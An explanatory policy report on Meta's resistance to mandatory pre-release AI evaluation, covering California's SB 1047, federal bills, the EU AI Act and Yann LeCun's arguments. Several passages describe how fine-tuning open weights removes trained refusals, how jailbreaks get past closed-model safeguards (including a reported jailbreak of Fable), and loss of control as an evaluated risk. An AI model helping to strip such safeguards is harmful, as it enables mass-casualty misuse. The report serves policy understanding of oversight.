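# Meta's opposition to binding pre-release evaluation of AI models in the United States and Europe

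## What is binding pre-release evaluation, and why do open weights complicate it?

Pre-release evaluation means assessing an AI model for dangerous capabilities before its developer offers it to the public. It is binding when a law requires it and a public authority can enforce that law; otherwise it depends on the company's promise. Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is one of the largest developers of AI models and became known in the field for publishing models that anyone can download. Since 2024 it has opposed or declined several rules in the United States and Europe that would require developers to assess powerful models before release, though it has backed some voluntary arrangements.

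The people who speak for Meta in this report are Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive; Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer; Rob Sherman, a policy vice-president; and Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until the end of 2025. LeCun often gave his own views rather than the company's.

### What evaluators look for

Evaluations focus on a few extreme dangers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests American models under voluntary agreements, concentrates on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The European list is slightly longer. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025), developers must pay special attention to weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control, in which the people meant to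 be running a model can no longer control it.

Legislators have tried to quantify this harm. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047, covered "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Both bills exclude harm from information that people could get elsewhere, so they focus on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what search engines, textbooks and other sources already make possible.

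A typical test for weapons risk asks the model hard laboratory questions and compares its answers with what experts know, or with what a novice could find unaided. For hacking, the evaluator gives the model tools and a practice network and sees how far it gets. Safeguards such as trained refusals and filters stop a model from giving dangerous help. A careful evaluator also runs the tests with these switched off, because a model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it.

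A bad result can lead the developer to add safeguards, delay the release or restrict it to chosen customers. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, cites the decision by Meta's rival Anthropic to withhold its model Mythos because of cybersecurity risks. By June, according to Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*, Anthropic was supplying Mythos only to selected partners and had built a second model, Fable 5, to offer the public many of the same capabilities. That month the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the latest versions of both models, and Anthropic complied by cutting off everyone. Anthropic could take all these steps because it ran the models on computers it controlled.

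A bad evaluation result can also have no consequences. The federal review that the White House was considering in May 2026 would not necessarily have stopped any release, and Hatheway objects that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight.

### Five kinds of requirement

Much of the argument about "testing" concerns rules that demand something less than a test, or something more. In rising order of strictness, a law can require that:

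1. the developer publishes a safety policy, setting out how it will find and manage severe risks;
2. the developer tests its own model before release;
3. an outside firm audits the developer, checking whether it followed its stated procedures;
4. an outside body tests the model itself, which is external evaluation;
5. a public authority approves the model before release.

Audits are easy to confuse with external evaluations because both involve outsiders, but an auditor may never interact with the model. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the yearly auditor would report whether a large developer had "substantially complied" with its own published framework, so a developer with a lax framework could follow it and pass. Under SB 1047, the auditor's job was to examine the company's compliance with the duties in the statute, which was a firmer standard, but the job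 did not include running new tests on the model.

SB 1047 combined self-testing with an audit. Before release, a developer would have had to assess whether its model could cause a critical harm, and record the results in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. The bill would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would have judged that risk themselves without needing state approval, but the state attorney general could have sued them afterwards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*). Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 and is much less demanding. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

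The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't specify how. The code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to do this. A company may decline to sign the code, but it must still comply with the Act. According to the Center for AI Safety, signatories may have to bring in outside evaluators when a model's risk exceeds that of models already on the EU market.

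Federal pre-release evaluation in 2026 ranges from voluntary access to something close to a licence. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI already had early-access arrangements by then. Meta had none when the New York Times reported on the matter on 23 June, according to The Straits Times' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*, and it told Reuters that it hoped to sign "soon".

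The FRONTIER Act would add a licensed "independent verification organization" to the yearly audit. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this requirement would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. Meta would very probably qualify, if it has trained a model large enough for the bill to apply. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough, which is a harder question than whether the developer followed its own rules. But the verifier would report at least every six months rather than at each release, and the bill does not expressly require it to test every model before release. Separately, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, but a developer would not need anyone's permission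 to launch.

Only the American AI Security Act comes close to requiring official approval before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency (NSA) for a 30-day review, which the government could extend by another 30 days. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but they could go ahead without doing so if the government missed its deadline.

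| Rule | Standing in early December 2026 | Strictest step it reaches | Must an outsider test the model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Vetoed | Outside audit, on top of self-testing | No |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Law | Published safety policy | No |
| EU AI Act with its code | Act binding, code voluntary | External evaluation, in some cases | Sometimes |
| Executive order (June 2026) | In force | None; access is voluntary | No |
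| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Outside audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Not expressly |
| American AI Security Act | Bill | Approval, with a deadline for the government | Yes, the NSA |

The bills may well change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without her Republican co-author. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a measure that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

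Most of the rules in the table would not require anyone outside the company to test a model. Describing Meta's position, or any company's, as "opposition to mandatory testing" is therefore too vague unless the description names the rule. SB 1047 would have required developers to test their own models and undergo an audit, and would have exposed them to lawsuits, but it would not have involved government testing. The American AI Security Act would give the government a say over the release itself.

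The lower steps also attract wider support. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told an industry conference that disclosure and third-party auditing already had backing from both large developers and safety advocates. The higher steps face a shortage of people who could do the work. Hatheway points out that most researchers able to evaluate frontier models, the most capable of their time, work for the companies that build them. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-sponsored the American AI Security Act, argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

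### Training compute and FLOP

A law of this kind needs some way to pick out the models it covers, ideally before anyone has tested them. Most of these texts use training compute, the total amount of arithmetic that went into training the model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. (FLOPS with a capital S usually means operations per second, which measures a computer's speed and not the size of a job.)

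The European threshold is 10²⁵ operations. SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act both use 10²⁶, ten times as many, and SB 1047 added a second condition, that the computing power cost more than $100 million. A data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and 16,000 such chips would take about six months.

A common approximation puts training compute at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). Llama 3.1, which Meta released for download in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters in its largest version and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

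6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is above the European threshold and below the Californian one, so whether a rule covers a Meta model can depend solely on the threshold it uses.

Compute is only a proxy for how dangerous a model is. Developers can estimate it in advance, which is a major advantage, but better methods can produce a more capable model with the same compute. The June executive order instead has the NSA's director decide which models are covered, using a classified benchmark of their hacking ability. This tracks danger more closely, at least for cyberattacks, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the order covers it.

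### One model, offered two ways

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. SB 1047 defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". Suppose a company has trained a model and wants the public to use it.

A company can put its model behind a website, where users send questions to the company's servers and get answers back without ever holding the model file. This is called closed access, and a model that people can reach only this way, or through the developer's other products or paid interface, is a closed model. If someone asks for help making a nerve agent, the company can filter the request, suspend the account or retrain the model the following week. These safeguards can fail, since users do find phrasings that get past filters and thieves might steal the file, but the company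 can see much of what is happening and respond to it.

Or the company can post the model file for download, and the model then has open weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run it without sending data to the company or asking permission. Researchers can study its inner workings, and start-ups can build on it at little cost. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) notes that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, acknowledged that open models spread access and help innovation. The download does not, however, include the website's filters. The model may still refuse the nerve-agent question, because training built that refusal into the weights, but users can change the weights by fine-tuning. This means training the model further on new data. People mostly use it to adapt a model to, say, medicine or another language, but it can also weaken or remove the refusals. The result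 is a derivative model, which the original developer may never hear about.

An evaluator has to assess a model differently when it is offered for download than when it runs on a company's website, even though the weights are identical. On the website, the evaluator can reasonably judge the whole product, including its filters and account checks. For the download, the evaluator has to ask what the model could do after a skilled outsider had removed its refusals and trained it on specialist material. This is harder to answer, and the same model could pass as a website product but fail as a download. Evaluating before release also matters more for a download, because the company cannot recall copies that people have already taken.

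Legislators have drafted rules that account for this difference. SB 1047 would have required developers to describe in detail how their testing addressed later modifications, including fine-tuning by others. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, would have become responsible for the result as the developer of a new covered model. The requirement to be able to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer controlled, so it exempted copies that others had downloaded. The FRONTIER Act gives the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had already assessed a model for its website would have to publish a new report before or when it posted the model for download.

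## What did Meta object to in California's SB 1047?

Meta was slow to speak publicly about SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and the Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1. During that time, Meta and Google mostly left trade associations to argue against it. On 25 June, Meta wrote to lawmakers and Governor Newsom's staff that the bill "fundamentally misunderstands" AI. *Big Tech and the little guy* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024) describes this as the first time the company had spoken out about AI regulation at state level.

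Rob Sherman, Meta's policy vice-president, wrote the five-page letter. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, he told Wiener that Meta shared his goal of developing the most capable models safely. He objected that the tests had no agreed standards, that developers would have to answer for harms they could not prevent, that the duties on open-source providers were unrealistic, and that companies would publish fewer models as a result. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* notes that Meta raised few objections to the bill's whistleblower protections.

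Legislators had amended the bill a week before Sherman wrote, and did so again in August. Some of his objections fit one version much better than another.

### What a developer would have had to do

The final text, which the California Legislature passed at the end of August, covered new models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the cost threshold, which would have risen only with inflation.

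Before training a model, the developer had to protect it against theft, build a way to shut it down and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out a testing procedure, explain how the tests accounted for later modifications, and state when the developer would shut the model down. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and give the Attorney General the full version on request.

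The bill would have required companies to assess whether a model could cause critical harm before releasing it or using it internally for anything other than training, evaluation and legal compliance.

| Duty in the final text | When | Outsider required? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity, shutdown capability, written protocol | Before training | No |
| Assessment for critical harm, test records, safeguards | Before release or ordinary internal use | No |
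| Signed statement of compliance to the Attorney General | Within 30 days of release, then yearly | No |
| Report of a safety incident | Within 72 hours of learning of it | No |
| Audit of compliance | Yearly from January 2026 | Yes |

So the developer itself would have carried out every step before release. The version under consideration when Sherman wrote was stricter. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, describes amendments that would have required a developer to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before each release, starting in 2028. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the hearing, according to the CalMatters transcript. The final text dropped the certificate and brought the yearly audits forward by two years.

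The Attorney General would have been mainly responsible for enforcement and could have sued a developer for breaking these duties. The civil penalty for breaking the safety duties was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. It applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also have sought an injunction, damages and punitive damages, and the bill did not cap the damages. An employee harmed by a breach of the bill's whistleblower rules could have sought a temporary injunction.

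### The missing standards

Sherman wrote that no benchmarks existed for the kind of safety testing in the bill, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use. He accused Wiener of "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". His claim about benchmarks was largely right in 2024. House Science Committee Democrats also wrote on 19 August that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to implement the bill were "significantly underdeveloped".

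The June text required a developer's protocol to name specific tests, and the results that would be "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" that the model and its derivatives posed no unreasonable risk. Its only explanation of "reasonable assurance" was that the term did not mean full or practical certainty. Sherman's objection to that wording was fair, because a developer would have had to decide in advance which score counted as safe enough, with no agreed measure to go by.

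The final text set an easier requirement: the developer had to describe a testing procedure that took "reasonable care" to evaluate the risk. Under this familiar legal standard, a court considers roughly whether a company did what a careful company in its position would have done, not what results it got. A court could have compared the developer's protocol with those of companies building similar models. A developer using the best methods available could therefore have complied even if those methods were poor.

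A developer still would not have known for certain whether its testing was adequate until a court ruled on it, perhaps after a disaster. Auditors would have had a harder time, because they would have started work in January 2026, a year before the state's January 2027 deadline for issuing its auditing rules.

Supporters, including the bill's sponsors in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, replied that the leading companies were already doing this kind of work. The committee's staff wrote that the required assessments broadly matched procedures the developers already claimed to follow. This weakens Sherman's argument considerably, because tests too crude to use in a law would also be too crude to justify a company's own decision to release a model. The lack of standards is an objection to a binding rule in particular only if the rule locks in a bad method or punishes an honest mistake.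 The August text mostly avoided both problems by requiring a yearly review of the protocol and using a reasonable-care test.

Wiener argued that the tests should be compulsory because company promises depend on who is in charge. In legislative hearings, he said nobody could know who would run these companies in five years, or what pressure for profit they would face.

### A stranger fine-tunes the model

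Sherman's complaint about liability was stronger. Korte and Gardiner summarise him as arguing that the bill would in effect make developers liable for situations they were not equipped to prevent. The committee's staff, who supported the bill, had raised much the same doubt a week earlier.

They were concerned about the point at which responsibility for a modified model passed to whoever had modified it. The amended June text set this at 3 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning, nearly a third of the compute that would bring a new model under the bill. Below that threshold, the original developer remained responsible, even though far less fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. The staff cited OpenAI's guidance that behaviour begins to shift after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. They compared this with a leaked figure of 13 trillion tokens for GPT-4's original training,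 which they warned might not be reliable. By those figures, a noticeable change takes about 65 million times less data than the original training. The staff wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of modifications.

Suppose that Meta trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of $200 million, and publishes the weights. A stranger downloads the model, spends $50,000 on fine-tuning that removes its refusals and adds specialist material, and uses the result to carry out a biological attack that kills many people. The stranger would be a criminal under existing law, but under SB 1047 Meta could also have been held legally responsible for the deaths.

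When Wiener introduced the bill, it did not clearly distinguish modifying a model from making a new one. By early June, the bill counted a copy as a derivative unless someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the original compute. The stranger's copy falls far below that threshold, so Meta would have been the responsible developer. Meta would have had to withhold the model if there was an unreasonable risk that someone could use it, or a derivative of it, to cause a critical harm. Meta could have escaped most of these duties by claiming a "limited duty exemption", but only with reasonable assurance that the model had no hazardous capability, even allowing for later modifications. After the attack, the dispute would have been about whether that assurance was reasonable.

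The committee's amendments of 18 June removed the exemption and replaced the 25% threshold with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Meta would still have been responsible for the $50,000 copy, and the protocol still had to provide reasonable assurance.

Under the final text, the Attorney General would have had to show that Meta broke one of its duties and, to win a penalty for the deaths, that the violation caused them. Meta would have had a good defence, even though people died, if before release it had fine-tuned the model to remove its refusals, found that the model added little to what a determined person could learn elsewhere, and kept the records. It would have been in serious trouble if it had tested only the version that refused harmful requests, or had seen worrying results and released the model anyway. The penalty for a first violation could have reached $20 million, and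 damages for mass casualties could have been many times that.

Suppose the stranger is a company that spends $40 million on fine-tuning and uses 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Because that is 20% of the original compute, the early June text would have left Meta responsible. The two later versions would have made the company the developer of a new covered model, with its own duty to test it.

| Version | Who answers for the $50,000 copy? | Who answers for the $40 million copy? | What Meta's protocol had to provide |
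| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early June 2024 | Meta | Meta | Reasonable assurance |
| Committee text, 18 June | Meta | The stranger | Reasonable assurance |
| Final text, August | Probably Meta, if it was careless | The stranger | Reasonable care |

The "probably" is needed because the bill was oddly drafted. In August Wiener added a $10 million condition to the fine-tuning rules. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* describes it as an exemption for anyone who spends less than that on fine-tuning an open model. The exemption protected the person doing the fine-tuning, but the same figure also appears in the definition of a derivative. That definition covers copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it excludes the $50,000 copy, so Meta's lawyers could have argued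 that the company owed no duty for that copy. The Attorney General could have replied that Meta's original model had "materially enabled" the attack, and that the testing duty expressly covered later modifications. Under the bill, courts were to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours the Attorney General's reading.

The final text of SB 1047 would have voided any contract term that shifted liability under the bill to someone else in exchange for using the model. A licence that required downloaders to accept all responsibility for what they do would therefore not have protected Meta from the Attorney General.

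Sherman was therefore right that a developer could have been liable for harm done with a copy it had never seen. His suggestion that it would have been liable for things it could do nothing about was less convincing, because the final text tied liability to what Meta did before publication, when it still had full control of the model. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill, told The Markup that companies were afraid because "liability is alien to tech", although most other American products were already subject to it.

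### Duties for open-source providers

Sherman also objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". The shutdown requirement had caused the most alarm among open-source developers, because they cannot shut down a copy of a model on someone else's computer. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that developers would have to build a shutdown capability into the models themselves.

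Legislators had largely dealt with this by the time Meta wrote. The early June text was already meant to exclude copies obtained under an open licence, though the Chamber found the wording hard to interpret. The committee's amendments of 18 June rewrote the definition so that developers did not have to be able to shut down derivatives outside their control, and the final text extended this exemption to the model itself. The duties on cybersecurity and reporting safety incidents also covered only derivatives that the developer controlled.

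That limit applied to only part of the bill. Meta would still have had to test for what derivatives might do, take reasonable care to stop them from causing critical harm, and hold back a model if the risk was unreasonable. These duties were worded the same for open and closed developers, but they would have been harder for an open developer to meet, because it cannot fix a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded. Meta might have needed little more than careful testing and paperwork to release a model with no dangerous capabilities. But if a model did have them, fine-tuning might have defeated every safeguard, and Meta's only lawful choice might have been not to publish it.

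Three other organisations with a strong interest in open models had similar worries. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that publishes its own models, and Hugging Face runs a website where people share them. They depend on others being free to publish and modify models and, unlike Meta, have no social-media business to protect. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August, a week before his last major amendments. They supported the bill's aims and praised its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, but asked for changes to the bill's "fundamental structure".

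The three organisations' main complaint, like Sherman's, was that developers would have to certify outcomes that nobody could responsibly certify, especially for derivatives. They compared this with asking the maker of a word processor to guarantee that no one would use it to type a ransom note. The comparison is poor, because a word processor gives a kidnapper almost no help that a pen would not, whereas the bill was aimed at models that gave an attacker new capabilities. But they were right that "reasonable assurance" was vague, and the phrase was no longer in the bill by the end of the month.

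They also warned that the compute threshold would soon catch start-ups and academics as computing became cheaper. They overlooked the second condition, that training cost more than $100 million, an amount the agency had no power to lower. Their request for a say in future thresholds was more successful. The final text required the agency to take input from the open-source community and reserved a seat for that community on the nine-member board that would approve the rules.

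The objection about derivatives can't be dismissed as a cover for Meta's commercial interests, because organisations with quite different interests raised it too, as did the committee's own staff. But the three organisations asked Wiener to fix specific parts of the bill.

### Would Meta have stopped publishing models?

Sherman's broadest claim was that developers would respond by keeping their models closed, which would hurt start-ups because they build on free models. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, he also wrote that the bill would "make the AI ecosystem less safe". One reason to believe this, given by Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, is that researchers and regulators can examine an open model more easily than a closed one. Testing a model before release does not remove that benefit, although deciding not to publish the model would.

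Wiener answered that the bill "doesn't cover startups" and "doesn't ban open sourcing". Both statements were accurate, at least for start-ups training models below the cost threshold, but they did not address Sherman's argument that start-ups would suffer indirectly if the companies the bill did cover stopped giving their models away.

The bill would not have affected any model that Meta had published by then, because all of them were below its compute threshold. Even the largest version of Llama 3.1, released a month after Sherman's letter, used less than 40% of the compute needed to reach it. The committee's staff estimated that a covered model would take about ten times as much compute as any model then in existence. A start-up building on Llama in 2024 could therefore have continued as before. The Los Angeles Times (2024) gives Meta's count of 20 million downloads for Llama 3, released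 in April, and The Markup puts the total for all Llama models at more than 300 million.

The risk lay with later models. A company considering whether to publish one would have faced compliance costs, which would probably have been modest next to training costs of over $100 million. It would have had to withhold the model if tests showed an unreasonable risk, as the bill intended. And it might have worried that, after a catastrophe, a court would find fault with its testing, because any gap would look obvious by then. Sherman's argument depends on this last concern, because it could discourage a company from publishing even a safe model. The concern is plausible, since damages were uncapped and no court had yet ruled on what "reasonable care" meant for AI. But neither Sherman nor Wiener had good evidence of how many releases it would prevent.

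Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill never took effect, so the progress of Chinese models since then can't show whether he was right about its impact. Wiener pointed to California's 2018 privacy law, which had prompted warnings that everyone would leave the state, and said nobody did. That is a fair answer to threats of relocation, but it is weaker evidence about whether Meta would have kept publishing weights.

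### The August amendments and the veto

The amendments of 15 August were an attempt to win over the bill's critics. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, another of the bill's sponsors, presents them as the product of discussions with industry, academics and open-source developers. Wiener said he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic, which had indicated in July that it could support an amended bill, and of many others in the industry.

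Meta did not follow Anthropic. It declined to discuss the amendments once they were public, and after both houses had passed the bill, IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* still counted Meta among its major opponents. About a week before the amendments, Kevin McKinley, who leads Meta's policy work in California, had called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", according to the Los Angeles Times. His remark suggests that Meta objected to the bill's design more than its wording, and that no likely set of amendments would have been enough.

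Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google and OpenAI as opponents alongside Meta, and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters. OpenAI argued that safety rules should come from the federal government. Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally act, but had no confidence that it would. Sherman had also complained of "regulatory fragmentation", meaning different rules in different places, and in late August the California Chamber of Commerce was still pressing for a national approach in its *Floor Alert* (2024) on behalf of a business coalition. Yann LeCun also attacked the bill, on broader grounds than Sherman's. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto it.

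Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, but not for Meta's reasons. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He wrote that it covered only the largest and most expensive ones, although smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

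The point about small models was reasonable, since compute is only a rough guide to danger. But a rule that also covered small models would have reached far more developers, including the start-ups that Sherman said he wanted to protect. Newsom also presented regulating by compute and evaluating a system's actual risks as alternatives, but SB 1047 did both. It used compute to determine which developers had to run an assessment, and the assessment then looked at what the model could do. His concern about the setting makes sense for a model that screens job applicants or advises doctors, but less sense for one that might help somebody build a weapon, because that help is equally dangerous wherever the person gets it.

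In his veto message, Newsom did not mention open-source software, modified copies or a developer's liability for what other people do with its model. He came closest to Sherman's letter when he wrote that rules should rest on "empirical evidence and science" and noted that the federal AI Safety Institute was still developing its guidance. He disagreed with the industry elsewhere, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that the state might well have to act alone if Congress did not. He then set up a working group to design a framework for frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Wiener introduced SB 53 the following year.

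## Why did Meta's chief AI scientist oppose regulating models before release?

Yann LeCun made a broader case against rules like SB 1047 than Meta's policy staff did. He argued that governments should not regulate AI research and development, while Sherman criticized a particular bill. LeCun was a respected researcher who had done early work on the image-recognition networks behind much of modern AI. In 2018 he shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both later supported SB 1047.

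LeCun made his case piecemeal, in posts, interviews and an appearance before the Senate. It rests on five claims:

1. The law should govern what people do with AI, and not research and development.
2. Current language models are too limited to cause a catastrophe.
3. Nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it will be built.
4. Rules on models would end open releases, which start-ups and academic researchers depend on.
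5. Large companies with closed models spread fear because regulation would protect them from competitors.

He could be right about some of these and wrong about others. In particular, a company may gain from a warning that is also true.

### Regulating the blender and not the motor

On 19 October 2023 LeCun told the Financial Times that regulating AI research and development was "incredibly counterproductive", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn*. He accepted regulation of products, however, as The Decoder notes. In October 2026 he still wanted rules to focus on practical applications, according to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026).

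Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, explained the idea more fully in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024). An electric motor is a technology, he wrote, and it becomes an application when someone puts it in a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. That might mean fewer guided bombs, but it would also mean no blenders or dialysis machines. Ng wanted regulators to examine the blender, because nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by looking at its motor. LeCun praised Ng's case against SB 1047 in a post on 12 July 2024, which Fortune (2024) reproduces. After the veto, Ng listed LeCun among the people who had helped defeat the bill in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024).

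Ng's approach works well for many of the harms AI can do. A model that screens job applicants may discriminate, and one that reads scans may miss a tumour. In both cases the law can hold the employer or hospital that chose to use the model to a standard, without anyone having ruled on the model itself. Governor Newsom made a related complaint in his veto message, that SB 1047 ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting.

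Regulating applications works badly against people who hide what they are doing. A blender has a known manufacturer, so a regulator can inspect the factory or order a recall. Someone who downloads a model, removes its refusals and uses it to attack a water system will not submit the modified model for inspection. The police may catch that person afterwards, but no one else controlled the model after its release, so there was no later point at which a rule about applications could have stopped the attack.

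Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that a company with a closed model can monitor its use, cut people off and change what the model will do. He said that after an uncontrolled release, the model is "entirely out of your hands" (quoted in NDTV, *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit*, 2026).

Amodei has an interest in this argument because he sells access to closed models, but an academic made much the same one when LeCun appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September 2023. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records the exchange. LeCun told the committee to think of the AI systems released so far as "basic infrastructure". He said they were not very useful until someone customised them and, like the internet's infrastructure, worked best when open. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George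 Washington University, agreed about the internet's basic protocols but was less convinced that this held for powerful individual models. He said a company that offers its model through an interface can set rules for who uses it, and a government could use the same interface to enforce its own rules.

Ng conceded part of this, writing that there was no known defence against fine-tuning an open model to remove its trained refusals. He added that closed models are vulnerable too, because users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards. That is true, but a company with a closed model can act when it learns of a jailbreak. Amazon warned officials about a jailbreak of Fable before the US government's June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to take both models down,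 which it could do because it had not published their weights.

The missing checkpoint is therefore a good answer to Ng about deliberate misuse. It has little force for hiring software or medical devices, because the law can regulate the employer or the hospital even if the model was a free download. It also applies more to hacking than to making a pathogen, because someone with a model's instructions for a pathogen still needs materials and equipment, which the law can control, while a hacker may need only a computer.

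Ng's comparison also assumes that a model adds as little to an attack as a motor adds to a bomb. Ammonium nitrate is a fertiliser with far more good uses than bad ones, but many governments restrict its sale because it would be too late to act once someone had made explosives from it. A model that supplied the scarce expertise for an attack would be closer to the fertiliser than to the motor.

### Cats, jets and human-level AI

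LeCun thought language models could do very little reasoning or planning. In his written Senate testimony, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he said that their ability to reason was limited, and that no AI system could clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher as a child can. He told TIME in February 2024 that language models could not plan anything beyond what they had been trained on, according to excerpts in OODA Loop's *Meta’s AI Chief Yann LeCun on AGI, Open-Source, and AI Risk* (2024). In June 2025 he called Amodei "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems", according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*.

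LeCun's argument about safety engineering concerned AI systems that did not exist yet. In June 2023, when Taylor (2023) reported his view that AI would not destroy humanity, he compared people who worried about this to someone in 1930 asking how to make a turbojet safe. Turbojets did not exist then, he said, and they later became extremely reliable (21st Century Chronicle). In the Financial Times interview that October, he changed the year to 1925 and said that debate about existential risk was premature until someone had designed a system that could learn as well as a cat. He accepted that machines would eventually be more intelligent than people in most areas, according to the text that Today in the Markets carries, but he thought people could build a "moral character" into them.

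The jet comparison is a poor objection to SB 1047, though it is reasonable against rules for superintelligent machines, since nobody can write a useful safety test for a machine of unknown design. The bill would have required developers to find out whether a model they had already built could help with a cyberattack or a weapon. Aviation authorities now certify each new type of airliner before it carries passengers. They base those checks on decades of experience, including crashes, and LeCun could fairly say that AI evaluators have nothing comparable. But this is an argument for modest tests that improve over time. Bengio (2024) also compared SB 1047 with the ordinary safety rules for cars, electrical appliances and buildings.

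Meta had already run such tests. LeCun told the senators that a group independent of the model's designers had spent thousands of hours trying to make Llama 2 produce dangerous or toxic output, and hackers at the DEF CON security conference had tried too. Meta had given the first Llama model only to vetted researchers, partly to learn what people would use it for. Meta could do all of this without knowing how anyone would build human-level AI.

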